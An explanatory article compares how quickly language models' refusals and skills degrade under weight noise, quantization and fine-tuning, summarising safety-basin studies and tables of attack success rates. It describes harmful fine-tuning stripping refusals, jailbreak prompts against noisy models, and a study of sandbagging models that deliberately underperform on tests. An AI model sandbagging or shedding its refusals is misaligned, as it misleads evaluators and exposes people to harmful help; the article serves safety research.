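# Whether safety is more fragile than capability when a language model's weights are perturbed

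## What it means to ask whether refusal or skill fails first

A chat model computes every reply from its weights, a fixed set of usually billions of numbers. The same weights make it refuse to help with a crime and let it solve an algebra problem, and changing them can damage either behaviour. Researchers disagree about which fails first. The answer matters because people often change the weights of released models to make the models smaller or adapt them to new tasks.

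Developers train the weights in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model language and general knowledge. Safety training comes later and uses much less data. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a study of how to preserve refusals, describes the usual method as instruction tuning (further training on example requests and good replies) combined with preference optimization (adjusting the model towards replies that people prefer), so that the model follows benign requests and refuses harmful ones. The weights saved at the end are the aligned checkpoint.

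To measure refusal, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share that the model declines. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share that succeeds, and the scoring rule determines what counts as success. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, search each reply for stock refusal phrases and count a success if they find none. The two rates add up to 100% under that rule. They also tried having a second model judge whether the reply is unsafe. The rates need not add up to 100% under that kind of rule, because a garbled reply is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Researchers measure skill with separate tests, such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

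A weight perturbation is any change added to the weights. Studies of refusal use three kinds:

- Noise adds a small random number to every weight.
- Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, commonly 4 or 8 instead of 16, by rounding it to one of a small set of values. People quantize models to save memory and speed up replies, so this perturbation occurs in ordinary use.
- Interpolation takes two models of the same design and evaluates mixtures on the straight line between their weights, for instance between the aligned checkpoint and a version that somebody has trained further.

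### Why the question arose

The suspicion that refusal is more fragile than skill came from fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a small dataset. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned two open chat models on harmful examples and tested them on the 520 requests of AdvBench, a standard list. Ten examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.2% to 85.2% for LLaMA2-7B-chat and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna-7B. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful data for ten steps. Its refusals collapsed, but its scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge stayed intact.

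Harmless data can have the same effect in a milder form. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that harmless training data weakens refusal and that small amounts of harmful data weaken it further. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the observation that a safety-trained model often refuses substantially less after fine-tuning on data from one specialist domain.

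A few steps of training move the weights only a short way. If that is enough to remove refusal but not skill, a natural guess is that the aligned checkpoint sits in a very narrow region of safe weights. In Peng and colleagues' geometric version of this guess, the earlier fine-tuning results might mean that the aligned model is a "cusp", a sharp corner from which safety drops immediately. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) develops a related idea in theory, deriving a law under which the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, at a rate that depends partly on how sharply alignment falls off around the checkpoint.

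Fine-tuning results are weaker evidence than they seem that refusal holds only in a narrow region of weight space. Training on harmful examples rewards the model for complying, so it pushes the weights in a direction that changes refusal quickly, without pushing against skill. Benign fine-tuning is better evidence because it is not aimed at refusal, but it still rewards the model for answering whatever it is asked, which supports skill but not refusal. A fairer comparison applies a single perturbation aimed at neither behaviour and measures both as it grows.

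### Landscapes and widths

A landscape is a plot of a score against the size of a perturbation. Peng and colleagues define it as

f(a) = S(θ + a·d)

where θ stands for all the weights of the aligned checkpoint, d for a direction (one number for each weight), a for the distance moved and S for the score. With the refusal rate or the ASR as S, the plot is a safety landscape. With accuracy on a skills test, it is a capability landscape. At a = 0 the model is the original one.

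For a random direction, they draw every entry of d from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and then rescale it layer by layer:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

The norm of layer i, ‖θᵢ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Dividing the random direction by its own norm and multiplying by ‖θᵢ‖ gives it the same norm as the layer, so a = 0.1 changes each layer by 10% of its norm. A random direction in millions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the weights, so the layer's norm grows by only about 0.5% at a = 0.1.

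The rescaling keeps arbitrary differences in weight size from affecting the plot. A network can often have larger weights in one place and smaller ones in another and still compute the same function. For example, *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) describes how the scale factors of a normalization step can move into the next weight matrix without changing any output. Noise of a fixed absolute size would degrade the two versions differently, even though their outputs are identical without it.

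Interpolation works without this step because the direction is the difference between two sets of weights, so a = 1 gives exactly the second model. But a then no longer gives the relative size of the change. Comparing interpolation with noise requires multiplying a by the norm of the difference in each layer and dividing by the norm of that layer's weights.

The width R(t) of a landscape is the largest a up to which the score stays within a tolerance t of its original value. Chen and colleagues use a similar definition, in which a model has a basin of size σ on a test if adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight lowers the expected score by no more than a tolerance τ. Their σ is in absolute units, so the same σ can correspond to different values of a in different layers. For example, σ = 0.002 corresponds to a = 0.1 in a layer with a root-mean-square weight of 0.02, and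 to a = 0.2 in a layer where it is 0.01.

The choice of tolerance can determine which behaviour appears to fail first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and scores 60% on a skills test. Refusal stays at 98% up to a = 0.2 and then drops to zero. The skill score starts falling immediately, to 58% at a = 0.05, and then declines linearly to 30%, half its original value, at a = 0.4.

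| Tolerance t (points) | Width of refusal | Width of skill | Which fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | skill |
| 14 | 0.20 | 0.20 | neither |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | refusal |

Every row describes the same model. Both the small and the large tolerance are reasonable, because a company that sells a coding assistant may care about losing two points of accuracy, while someone worried about a model that is still useful after its refusals have gone will accept a much larger loss of skill. A claim that refusal fails first is therefore incomplete without a stated tolerance.

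The invented curves resemble what Peng and colleagues report, a flat safety basin with a steep edge and a skill score that declines gradually. Chen and colleagues attribute that contrast mainly to the kind of score used, since one is based on the text a model writes and the other on the probabilities it gives to fixed text.

Measured widths are also coarser than the definition suggests. Peng and colleagues take 20 steps along each axis from −0.5 to 0.5, so their points are 0.05 apart. Their landscapes use 80 harmful requests, so a single changed reply moves the ASR by 1.25 percentage points, and a tolerance smaller than that is meaningless. The direction is also random. They drew eight random directions for LLaMA2-7B-chat and computed a summary score of safety across the landscape. The average score over three directions was already close to the average over all eight.

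### Noise and rounding on one scale

A 4-bit model is a single set of weights, so quantization gives one point to compare with the curve from adding noise. Placing that point on the noise axis requires the size of the rounding error relative to the weights. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) defines this relative error for each layer as the norm of the difference between the rounded and original weights, divided by the norm of the original weights, with an average over the squares if the rounding is random. Layer-wise normalized noise at distance a has a relative size of exactly a, so a quantized layer with a relative error of 0.09 belongs at a = 0.09.

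For the simplest kind of quantization the relative error follows from a short calculation. The method splits a layer into small groups of weights, here 64, and lays an evenly spaced grid over each group from its lowest to its highest value. With b bits the grid has 2ᵇ levels, so the step between neighbouring levels is

Δ = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution around zero, the highest of 64 weights lies on average about 2.35 standard deviations above zero and the lowest about as far below, so the range is about 4.7 standard deviations. Four bits give 16 levels with 15 gaps between them, so the step is 4.7/15, or about 0.31 standard deviations.

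Rounding moves each weight to the nearest level, which is at most half a step away. If every error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 is equally likely, the mean squared error is Δ²/12 and the typical error is Δ/√12, or 0.31/3.46 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations. Because the weights centre on zero, their own typical size is one standard deviation. The ratio of the two norms is thus about 9%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

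| Bits | Gaps in the grid | Step (standard deviations) | Error relative to the layer's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.018 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.31 | 9% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.67 | 19% |

On a landscape with points 0.05 apart, 8-bit quantization moves the weights a tenth of the way to the first point, and 4-bit quantization moves them nearly as far as the second. If refusal or skill has a width of around 0.1, 4-bit quantization comes close to the edge, while 8-bit stays well inside it.

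The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly within a step, which Jokar describes as exact only for very fine grids and good but not exact at four bits. The result also depends on group size, because a larger group has more extreme weights and so a wider range. The 4-bit error is about 8% with groups of 32, about 10% with groups of 128, and about 21% with a single grid for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, notes that for a popular 4-bit format, the distribution of the scaled values that the grid has to cover changes with group size. The error also depends on the rule for placing the grid. A symmetric grid, which reaches equally far on both sides of zero, gives an error nearer 11%.

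The Gaussian assumption has some support. Blumenberg, Graave and Fingscheidt (2025), in *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)*, designed 4-bit grids from that assumption alone. They optimized the grids for either squared or absolute error, and on three real models each kind of grid achieved the lower error of the type it was optimized for. *Block Format Error Bounds and Optimal Block Size Selection* (2022) compares theoretical errors for Gaussian data with the errors on the weights of GPT2-XL, an older language model.

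The assumption fails where a group contains an outlier. One weight ten standard deviations from zero would widen its group's range from 4.7 to about 12.4 and the step from 0.31 to about 0.82, so every ordinary weight in the group would be rounded more coarsely. In Jokar's example of 15 ordinary weights and one outlier on a 4-bit grid, the error, converted from decibels, is about 14% of the group's norm. It falls to about 8% once a mathematical transform has spread the outlier over the whole group.

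Many methods also depart from plain rounding. Some use sample text to adjust the weights so that each layer's outputs stay close to the original. On a given grid, rounding to the nearest level gives the smallest weight error, so these methods accept an equal or larger change in the weights in exchange for a smaller change in what the model computes. Quantization may skip some of the weights, but this matters less within a layer, because the seven matrices per layer that Jokar lists as its target hold nearly all of the layer's weights.

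There is evidence that perturbations of equal size do nearly equal damage to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, though equal size does not guarantee equal damage in general. For small errors, a theorem by Malinovskii and colleagues states that the rise in perplexity is approximately a sum over layers, in which each layer contributes its squared relative error times a constant that depends on the layer but not on the quantization method. To estimate these constants, they use a matched perturbation, an artificial change of the same size as a rounding error but with a different pattern. They add Gaussian noise to one layer at a time, at 15 different sizes, and record the rise in perplexity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions were close to the measured perplexity of quantized models above about 3 bits but failed below that.

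This is good support for a common scale, with two reservations. First, the quantizer in that test rotates the weights so that they look Gaussian before it rounds them, which probably makes its errors more like noise than those of plain rounding. Second, the theorem covers perplexity, which is smooth, and assumes that perplexity is at a local minimum at the original weights. It is not obvious that refusal is smooth or at a local minimum there.

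Results on real models give a sense of how a 9% error affects skill. Blumenberg and colleagues quantized Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 3B to 4 bits in groups of 64 with NF4, the format that Yoshida examined. Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.0% to 52.3%, and Qwen's fell from 65.1% to 63.0%. The 9% figure applies only roughly here because NF4 spaces its levels unevenly. With losses of about two points, both models have failed on skill if the tolerance is one point but not if it is five, so the choice of tolerance begins to matter at about this size of loss.

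### Three views

One view, which grew out of the safety basin that Peng and colleagues found, is that refusal survives random changes to the weights about as large as those most skills survive. A rival view is that refusal fails first, so noise or quantization can leave a model nearly as capable as before but noticeably more likely to comply with harmful requests. A third view is that neither reliably fails first, because the order depends on the model, the perturbation and the test.

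## The view that refusal is as robust as most skills

The evidence for this view comes from adding random noise to the weights, which targets neither refusal nor skill. If refusal were unusually fragile, a little noise should remove it while the model could still do mathematics or write code. Two research groups added noise to open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and both found that refusal barely changed up to a certain amount of noise. One group also compared refusal with several skills and found that in two of the three models, refusal survived as much noise as general knowledge did.

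### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues began this line of work with four chat models: Vicuna-7B-v1.5, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, LLaMA3-8B-instruct and LLaMA2-7B-chat. They gave noisy copies of each model the first 80 AdvBench requests and searched the replies for refusal phrases. They turned off random sampling, so any difference between two replies to the same request came from the weights.

For all four models, the attack success rate stayed at its original level near the aligned checkpoint, then rose almost vertically beyond a certain amount of noise. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. Its width and depth differed between models, but all four tolerated more noise than the fine-tuning results had suggested.

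A single random line could mislead, so they also plotted the ASR over a plane spanned by two random directions:

f(a, b) = S(θ + a·d₁ + b·d₂)

The typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is √(2/(πn)), or about 0.00001 when n is 7 billion, so the second direction is practically independent of the first. The basins appeared in the plane too. They also appeared when Peng and colleagues replaced the phrase search with LLaMAGuard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and when they replaced AdvBench with requests covering 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. The flat region therefore does not depend on one particular list of phrases or requests.

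To compare models, they defined a summary score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR) over the sampled points where the ASR is below 100

A noisy copy that refuses everything contributes 100 to the VISAGE score, and a copy with an ASR of 60% contributes 40. Because the formula leaves out copies with an ASR of 100%, VISAGE measures how deep a basin is, and a narrow basin could score as high as a wide one. Peng and colleagues leave a measure of width to future work, so their ranking of the models does not show which model's refusals survive the most noise.

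VISAGE also depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's request. LLaMA2's default prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful content. Peng and colleagues tried it on the other models and also tried removing the prompt altogether:

| Model | Own default prompt | No prompt | LLaMA2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
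| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | (has none) | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Every model with a default prompt scored lower without it. The older Mistral model lost 53 points, so even its less heavily perturbed copies complied with most requests. Without a prompt, one Vicuna model refused less often at its original weights than at some slightly noisy ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that its training rarely included an empty prompt.

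In these results, the same weights have a deep basin with one prompt and a shallow one with another, so the robustness of a model's refusals depends partly on the prompt. The small differences in the table are weak evidence, because the paper reports a score of 77.4 for Vicuna-7B-v1.5 in one place and 73.3 in another.

### Refusal and skill on the same random line

A flat safety curve supports the view only if skill curves do not stay flat under much larger perturbations. Peng and colleagues checked this in one model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, using the same random direction for three MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy.

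The scores changed gradually, without the steep drop in the safety curve. Peng and colleagues describe skill as highest at the original weights and declining from there, but two of the three subjects do not quite fit. Algebra had a second peak at a = 0.2, and foreign policy was slightly better at a = 0.15 than at the original weights. The noise is unlikely to have improved the model's algebra. The algebra test has 100 questions with four options each, so guessing earns 25% on average, and the score of a model with a true accuracy of 30% has a standard error of almost five points. A score that starts so close to chance also has little room to fall, which can make the skill look more robust than it is.

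Results from three subjects in one model are weak evidence about skill in general. They suggest that skill did not collapse at noise levels up to about a = 0.2, which is roughly the relative error of 3-bit rounding.

The model's replies show more clearly what happens further out. Peng and colleagues printed its answers to two prompts at five points along a random line. One prompt was an arithmetic problem that asked for a company's total spending over two years, given $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. The other asked for a tutorial on creating and spreading computer viruses.

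| a | Arithmetic problem | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | incoherent text | incoherent text |
| −0.25 | correct, $12,000 | complies |
| 0 | correct, $12,000 | refuses |
| +0.25 | fails to give the total | refuses |
| +0.5 | incoherent text | incoherent text |

At a = −0.25, the model still did the arithmetic correctly but failed to refuse the harmful request. At a = +0.25, it still refused the request but wrongly objected that the arithmetic problem lacked information. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that refusal is more fragile than arithmetic, and the second would suggest the opposite. The two results deserve equal weight because a random direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn.

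The two prompts show that the direction of the noise can change which behaviour fails first, but they are too few to establish where either generally fails. A fair comparison has to average over many requests and, preferably, several directions. The compliant reply is also less alarming than its label suggests, because it opens by advising the reader to identify the needs of the person or organization being helped, which is closer to garbled business advice than to a method for making a virus.

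A further test of LLaMA2-7B-chat counts partly against the view. Peng and colleagues measured the perplexity of noisy copies on the 80 prompts of MTBench, a set of conversational tasks. Perplexity stayed low even where the ASR was high, and rose only beyond about a = 0.4 in either direction. So at some noise levels the model still writes fluently but no longer reliably refuses. But fluent writing is the least demanding of the abilities involved. The reply at a = +0.25 was also fluent, yet it got a very easy problem wrong. The test therefore does not show whether refusal fails before mathematics or programming.

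### Basins for skills as well

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, which they later revised as *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape*. They tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B-2410 and plotted four scores for each: MMLU for what they call basic capability, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for coding and AdvBench for safety.

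The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight, and it is not adjusted for the size of a model's weights. The plot for Qwen extends to σ = 0.01 and the plots for Llama and Mistral to about half of that, but Qwen is not necessarily more robust, because its weights may be larger. Comparing two tests on the same model is more reliable because both are run under the same noise, and the view that refusal is as robust as most skills depends on this kind of comparison.

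Chen and colleagues found basins for skills as well as for safety. Each score stayed nearly constant up to some amount of noise and then collapsed, whereas the differently scored skill curves of Peng and colleagues had changed gradually. The widths compared as follows:

- In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the basic capability basin, which was the widest of the four. The coding basin was narrower.
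- In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the basic capability basin.

The results for Llama and Qwen are the strongest evidence for the view. As noise increased, these models lost the ability to write working programs while they still refused harmful requests, and refusal was among the last behaviours they lost. Adding random noise to either model would therefore not have produced one that complied with harmful requests and could still program well.

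Mistral is an exception. Chen and colleagues conclude that it may be more likely than the other two models to lose safety when fine-tuned on new data. This one exception rules out a general law that refusal is as robust as basic capability, but three models are too few to estimate how common such exceptions are.

The group describes a nested pattern in which pretraining creates a large basin of basic capability, and later training creates smaller basins for mathematics, coding and safety inside it. Part of this nesting is close to inevitable, because a model that can no longer write a coherent sentence cannot refuse in recognizable words, solve a problem or write a program. No specific basin should therefore extend far beyond the region where the model can use language. The nesting itself is less informative than how close each specific basin comes to that outer limit. In Llama and Qwen,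 the refusal basin reached the limit, while the coding basin fell short of it.

The evidence for how the basins arose is weaker than the evidence for their widths. Chen and colleagues tested only finished chat models, because they found that base models (models after pretraining alone) could not hold a conversation and so could not be scored. They did not observe one basin forming during one stage of training and another forming inside it later, though this is a plausible interpretation of the curves they measured in the finished models.

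Their plots also don't show the original scores. They rescaled each curve to run from 0, its best score, to 1, its worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal falls from 99% to zero and coding falls from 60% to zero. A tenth of the rescaled height is then 9.9 points of refusal but only 6 points of coding. Two curves that start rising from 0 at the same σ have equal widths if the tolerance is a share of the total fall, but their widths may differ slightly if the tolerance is a fixed number of points, such as two. Because these curves rise so steeply, the difference is probably small.

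### How much depends on the draw of noise

Peng and colleagues found that safety sometimes failed before capability and sometimes after it along a single random line through weight space, while Chen and colleagues report that different random directions give nearly identical landscapes. These findings are compatible because a small shift in the probabilities of a few words can change a single reply without much effect on the average over a whole test. The average varies much less because different draws of noise can change the replies to different requests.

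To put a limit on this variation, Chen and colleagues used a statistical test. The quantity of interest is the average score over all possible draws of noise of a given size, which nobody can compute exactly. They drew samples and applied the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard method that converts a number of successes in yes-or-no trials into a lower limit on the true success rate. They allowed a 1% chance that the limit is wrong. If all n trials succeed, the limit is

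p = 0.01^(1/n)

so 44 successes in 44 trials would be enough to put the true rate at 90% or higher.

For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, they established an average safety score of at least 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.003. This bound is stronger evidence than a curve drawn along one direction because it covers the whole distribution of random directions, though only on average. If noisy copies of the model fail on 10% of requests overall, 20% of the copies could fail on half of their requests while the rest never fail. This is unlikely given how similar the landscapes looked, but the bound does not exclude it.

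The test also measures only safety, so it supports the claim that Qwen's refusals withstand this amount of noise. The claim that they withstand as much noise as other skills do still depends on the curves.

If Qwen's weights have a root-mean-square size of 0.02, noise with σ = 0.003 is 15% of that size, which is more than the 9% error from simple 4-bit rounding. Larger weights would lower this percentage. The conversion does not affect the comparison between refusal and skill, because both curves share the same axis.

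### Larger models have wider basins

Both groups found wider basins in larger models. Peng and colleagues found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2-chat than in the 7-billion-weight version. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The basins grew with model size for all four tests, and those of the largest model were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-weight model.

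The two results strengthen each other because the groups measured noise differently. An increase in σ alone could be due to the larger model having larger weights. Peng and colleagues measured noise relative to the weights and saw the same trend, though only for safety and only for one pair of models.

Greater size therefore seems to make both refusal and skill more robust. This is what we would expect under this view if one general property of large networks makes both robust. It does not settle which fails first, because the basins for refusal and skill can both grow while one remains narrower than the other. The effect of size is also a reason to be careful about applying results from models of 7 or 8 billion weights to much larger ones.

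### Why noise might treat refusal and skill alike

There is a simple reason to expect random noise to affect both behaviours similarly. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix of weights W. If somebody adds independent Gaussian noise E with standard deviation σ to the matrix, the output becomes

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

and each entry of the error Ex is a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ·‖x‖. The size of the error depends on the length of the input and on nothing else about it. Language models usually rescale the inputs of their layers to similar lengths, so a request for help with a crime and an algebra problem meet errors of about the same size.

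This argument shows only that noise does not specifically target refusal. Equal disturbances can still affect two behaviours differently, for example if a model is almost as likely to show one of them as not. Tasks also differ in how many correct steps they need. A program usually fails if one line is wrong, whereas a refusal still works if it is clumsily worded. This may partly explain why coding had a narrower basin than safety in two of the three models.

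Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that basins exist because large models have far more weights than they need, so many different settings of the weights lie close together and give nearly the same behaviour. They cite studies in which researchers removed parts of a language model with little effect until, past some point, it quickly lost the ability to converse. If general redundancy is the cause, it should protect refusal as well as other skills.

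They also tried to widen a basin on purpose. Ordinary training computes each update at the current weights, whereas their method adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the update there and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also work well. After four passes over a conversational dataset, Qwen2.5-0.5B could hold a basic conversation under noise that made the original model incoherent.

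Within its wider basin, the model performed only about as well as one trained on the conversational data without pretraining. Chen and colleagues think the method would have to start during pretraining, which they could not afford to test. The experiment is evidence that training can change the width of a basin. It measured conversation rather than refusal, so it leaves open whether anyone can widen the safety basin without losing skill.

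### What the view covers

The view is about typical random changes. In a space of billions of dimensions, these are a special kind of change, because a random perturbation spreads itself thinly over every direction. Noise with σ = 0.003 on 7 billion weights has a total length of

0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251

but its component along any one direction chosen in advance is typically only about 0.003. If a few particular directions quickly remove refusal, random noise will hardly move the model along them. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in each of their three models and found that every score collapsed after a very short move along it. A wide basin under random noise is therefore compatible with the rapid loss of refusal under harmful fine-tuning.

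Chen and colleagues also derived what a random-noise basin can guarantee about directions in general. Let p be the average score, between 0 and 1, of noisy copies around the original weights. If somebody moves the weights by Δ in any direction at all, the average score of noisy copies around the new weights is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, which gives the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below a given value. For Qwen, p = 0.9 gives Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 1.28. The guaranteed score falls to one half when ‖Δ‖/σ reaches the same number, which happens at a distance of about 0.0038. Random noise of length 251 left the model safe on average, so the guarantee for arbitrary directions covers a distance about 65,000 times shorter.

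Chen and colleagues list 0.1 as the size of the guaranteed region. That is about 26 times what their formula gives with these values, but even 0.1 is tiny next to 251. The guarantee is a lower limit, and most directions are far less harmful than the worst one. The small region shows how little we can guarantee about a deliberately chosen direction from the average over random ones.

The evidence also concerns plain harmful requests, which the original models refused almost every time. Peng and colleagues saw a different pattern with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. They tested six that had succeeded against LLaMA2-7B-chat in earlier work. Four succeeded again, but the success rate was much lower on some copies with slight noise added to the weights. They attribute this to the prompts being very sensitive to the exact weights. Six prompts are too few for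 a firm estimate, but the result shows that small amounts of noise can increase refusal as well as reduce it.

Within these limits, the view is plausible for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and wrong for Mistral-8B. It implies that, if rounding errors behave like random noise of the same size, quantizing a model like Llama or Qwen should degrade coding first and should not degrade refusal before general knowledge.

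## The view that refusal fails first: evidence from injected noise

Other noise experiments have led researchers to the opposite conclusion, that refusal fails while most capability remains. The narrow safety basin that Chen and colleagues found in Mistral fits this view. Much of the other evidence comes from adding noise to a model's activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer as it processes and generates text. Only experiments that add noise to the weights are directly comparable with the safety basins.

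### Noise in the activations

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models. The rate of harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, while chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, stayed largely intact. Models with more safety fine-tuning were no better protected.

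The phrase "up to 27%" could mean a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If a model originally gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, a relative rise of 27% would take it to 12.7%, which is a small effect, while a rise of 27 percentage points would take it to 37%, which is a serious one. Either way, 27% is the largest rise reported, so it does not describe a typical model.

The finding about reasoning is the most relevant to whether refusal fails before capability. Chain-of-thought reasoning is fairly demanding, because one wrong step can spoil the answer. If it still works under noise that weakens refusal, refusal has failed first, at least for that kind of noise.

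But activation noise does not always weaken refusal. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) studies models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times.

When noise of amplitude 2 was added to the Ouro Thinking models, their reasoning was cut short, they opened their answers with a refusal instead, and their refusal rate rose. Reasoning failed first while the models still refused, which is the reverse of the order that Shahani and colleagues report.

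### Why activation noise is not weight noise

A fixed error E in a layer's weights shifts its output for an input x by Ex, and each entry of that shift is a sum of terms Eᵢⱼxⱼ. If the entries of E are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ², the variances of the terms add up:

Var[(Ex)ᵢ] = σ²(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) = σ²·‖x‖²

For an input of 4,096 numbers with a typical size of 1, ‖x‖² is 4,096. Weight noise with σ = 0.002 then shifts each output randomly, with a variance of about 0.016 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. For a single token (a word or piece of a word), adding Gaussian noise of that size directly to the layer's output would produce the same distribution of shifts.

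Weight noise and activation noise begin to differ at the next token. The error E stays in the weights, so identical inputs always get identical shifts. For two different inputs x and y, the covariance of the shifts is σ²(x·y), so their correlation is the cosine of the angle between x and y, and similar inputs get similar shifts. Activation noise is usually redrawn at every token, so its errors are uncorrelated even when the inputs are the same.

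Later layers combine information from many tokens. Averaging 25 independent errors of equal size shrinks them to a fifth, but averaging identical errors does not shrink them, so weight noise is worse in this respect. But fresh noise gives the model a new chance to slip at every token. If that chance were 1%, an invented figure, a reply of 100 tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one slip.

The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, the hidden state. A weight error disturbs only what its own layer adds, but noise in the hidden state also disturbs everything earlier layers have added.

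No single factor therefore converts an activation-noise level into a distance on a safety landscape. A model can have a wide safety basin under weight noise and still refuse less under activation noise, so the results of Shahani and colleagues do not contradict those of Peng and colleagues. Rounding errors in stored weights are fixed, as weight noise is, so weight noise is the closer stand-in for quantization.

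### Weight noise and hidden skills

Some evidence from weight noise concerns sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) rather than refusal. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) prompted some models to underperform and fine-tuned others to do so, then added Gaussian noise to the weights.

Noise normally lowers test scores, but it could considerably raise the scores of these underperforming models. A score rises like this only if the tendency to underperform weakens while the underlying skill remains, so a single score shows which failed first.

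Gains on multiple-choice tests need careful interpretation, because a sandbagging model can score below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Noise that merely makes the model guess would then raise its score without uncovering any skill.

Refusal resembles sandbagging in that later training adds a behaviour that hides an existing skill. The parallel makes it more plausible that refusal fails first, but underperforming may be harder to sustain, since a model often has to tell a right answer from a wrong one and then give the wrong one, whereas a refusal can be the same short sentence every time. In the Llama and Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested, refusal was among the last behaviours to fail, so added behaviours do not always fail before skills.

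### Refusal and skill under the same noise

A direct test has to measure refusal and skill in the same noisy models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct in *Aligned but Fragile*. They measured skill as average accuracy on 11 standard tasks and recorded perplexity on Wikipedia text. To measure safety, they used requests from HarmBench, another standard list, and scored the replies with HarmBench's own classifier, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and a search for refusal phrases at the start of the reply.

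Their activation noise has a standard deviation of α times that of the activations. They describe their weight noise as absolute but do not state the unit of σ. A standard deviation of 1 would swamp weights whose typical size is a few hundredths, so σ is presumably a multiple of some much smaller unit. The results for Llama were as follows, with accuracy and the three attack success rates in percent:

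| Perturbation | Perplexity | Skill | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0 | 14.2 | 12.0 | 16.5 |
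| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 23.7 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9 | 25.7 | 37.3 | 31.5 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.12 | 22.3 | 51.8 | 23.3 | 62.7 | 56.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that safety remains fragile under simple perturbations. The ASR did rise at every noise level, and at σ = 2 the phrase search found more than twice as many replies without a refusal as in the original model. That is a substantial change for someone worried about misuse, since the model is still useful.

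It is much less clear whether refusal failed *first* under weight noise. At σ = 1, the model lost 2.9 points of skill, and the ASR rose by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the scoring rule. Each lost point of skill is also a larger share of the model's ability than it seems, because guessing earns part of the score. One heavily quantized version of Qwen2 had a perplexity above 3,000, so it could no longer predict ordinary text, but it still averaged 31% on the same 11 tasks. If a broken model scores roughly 31%, Llama could lose only about 36 points.

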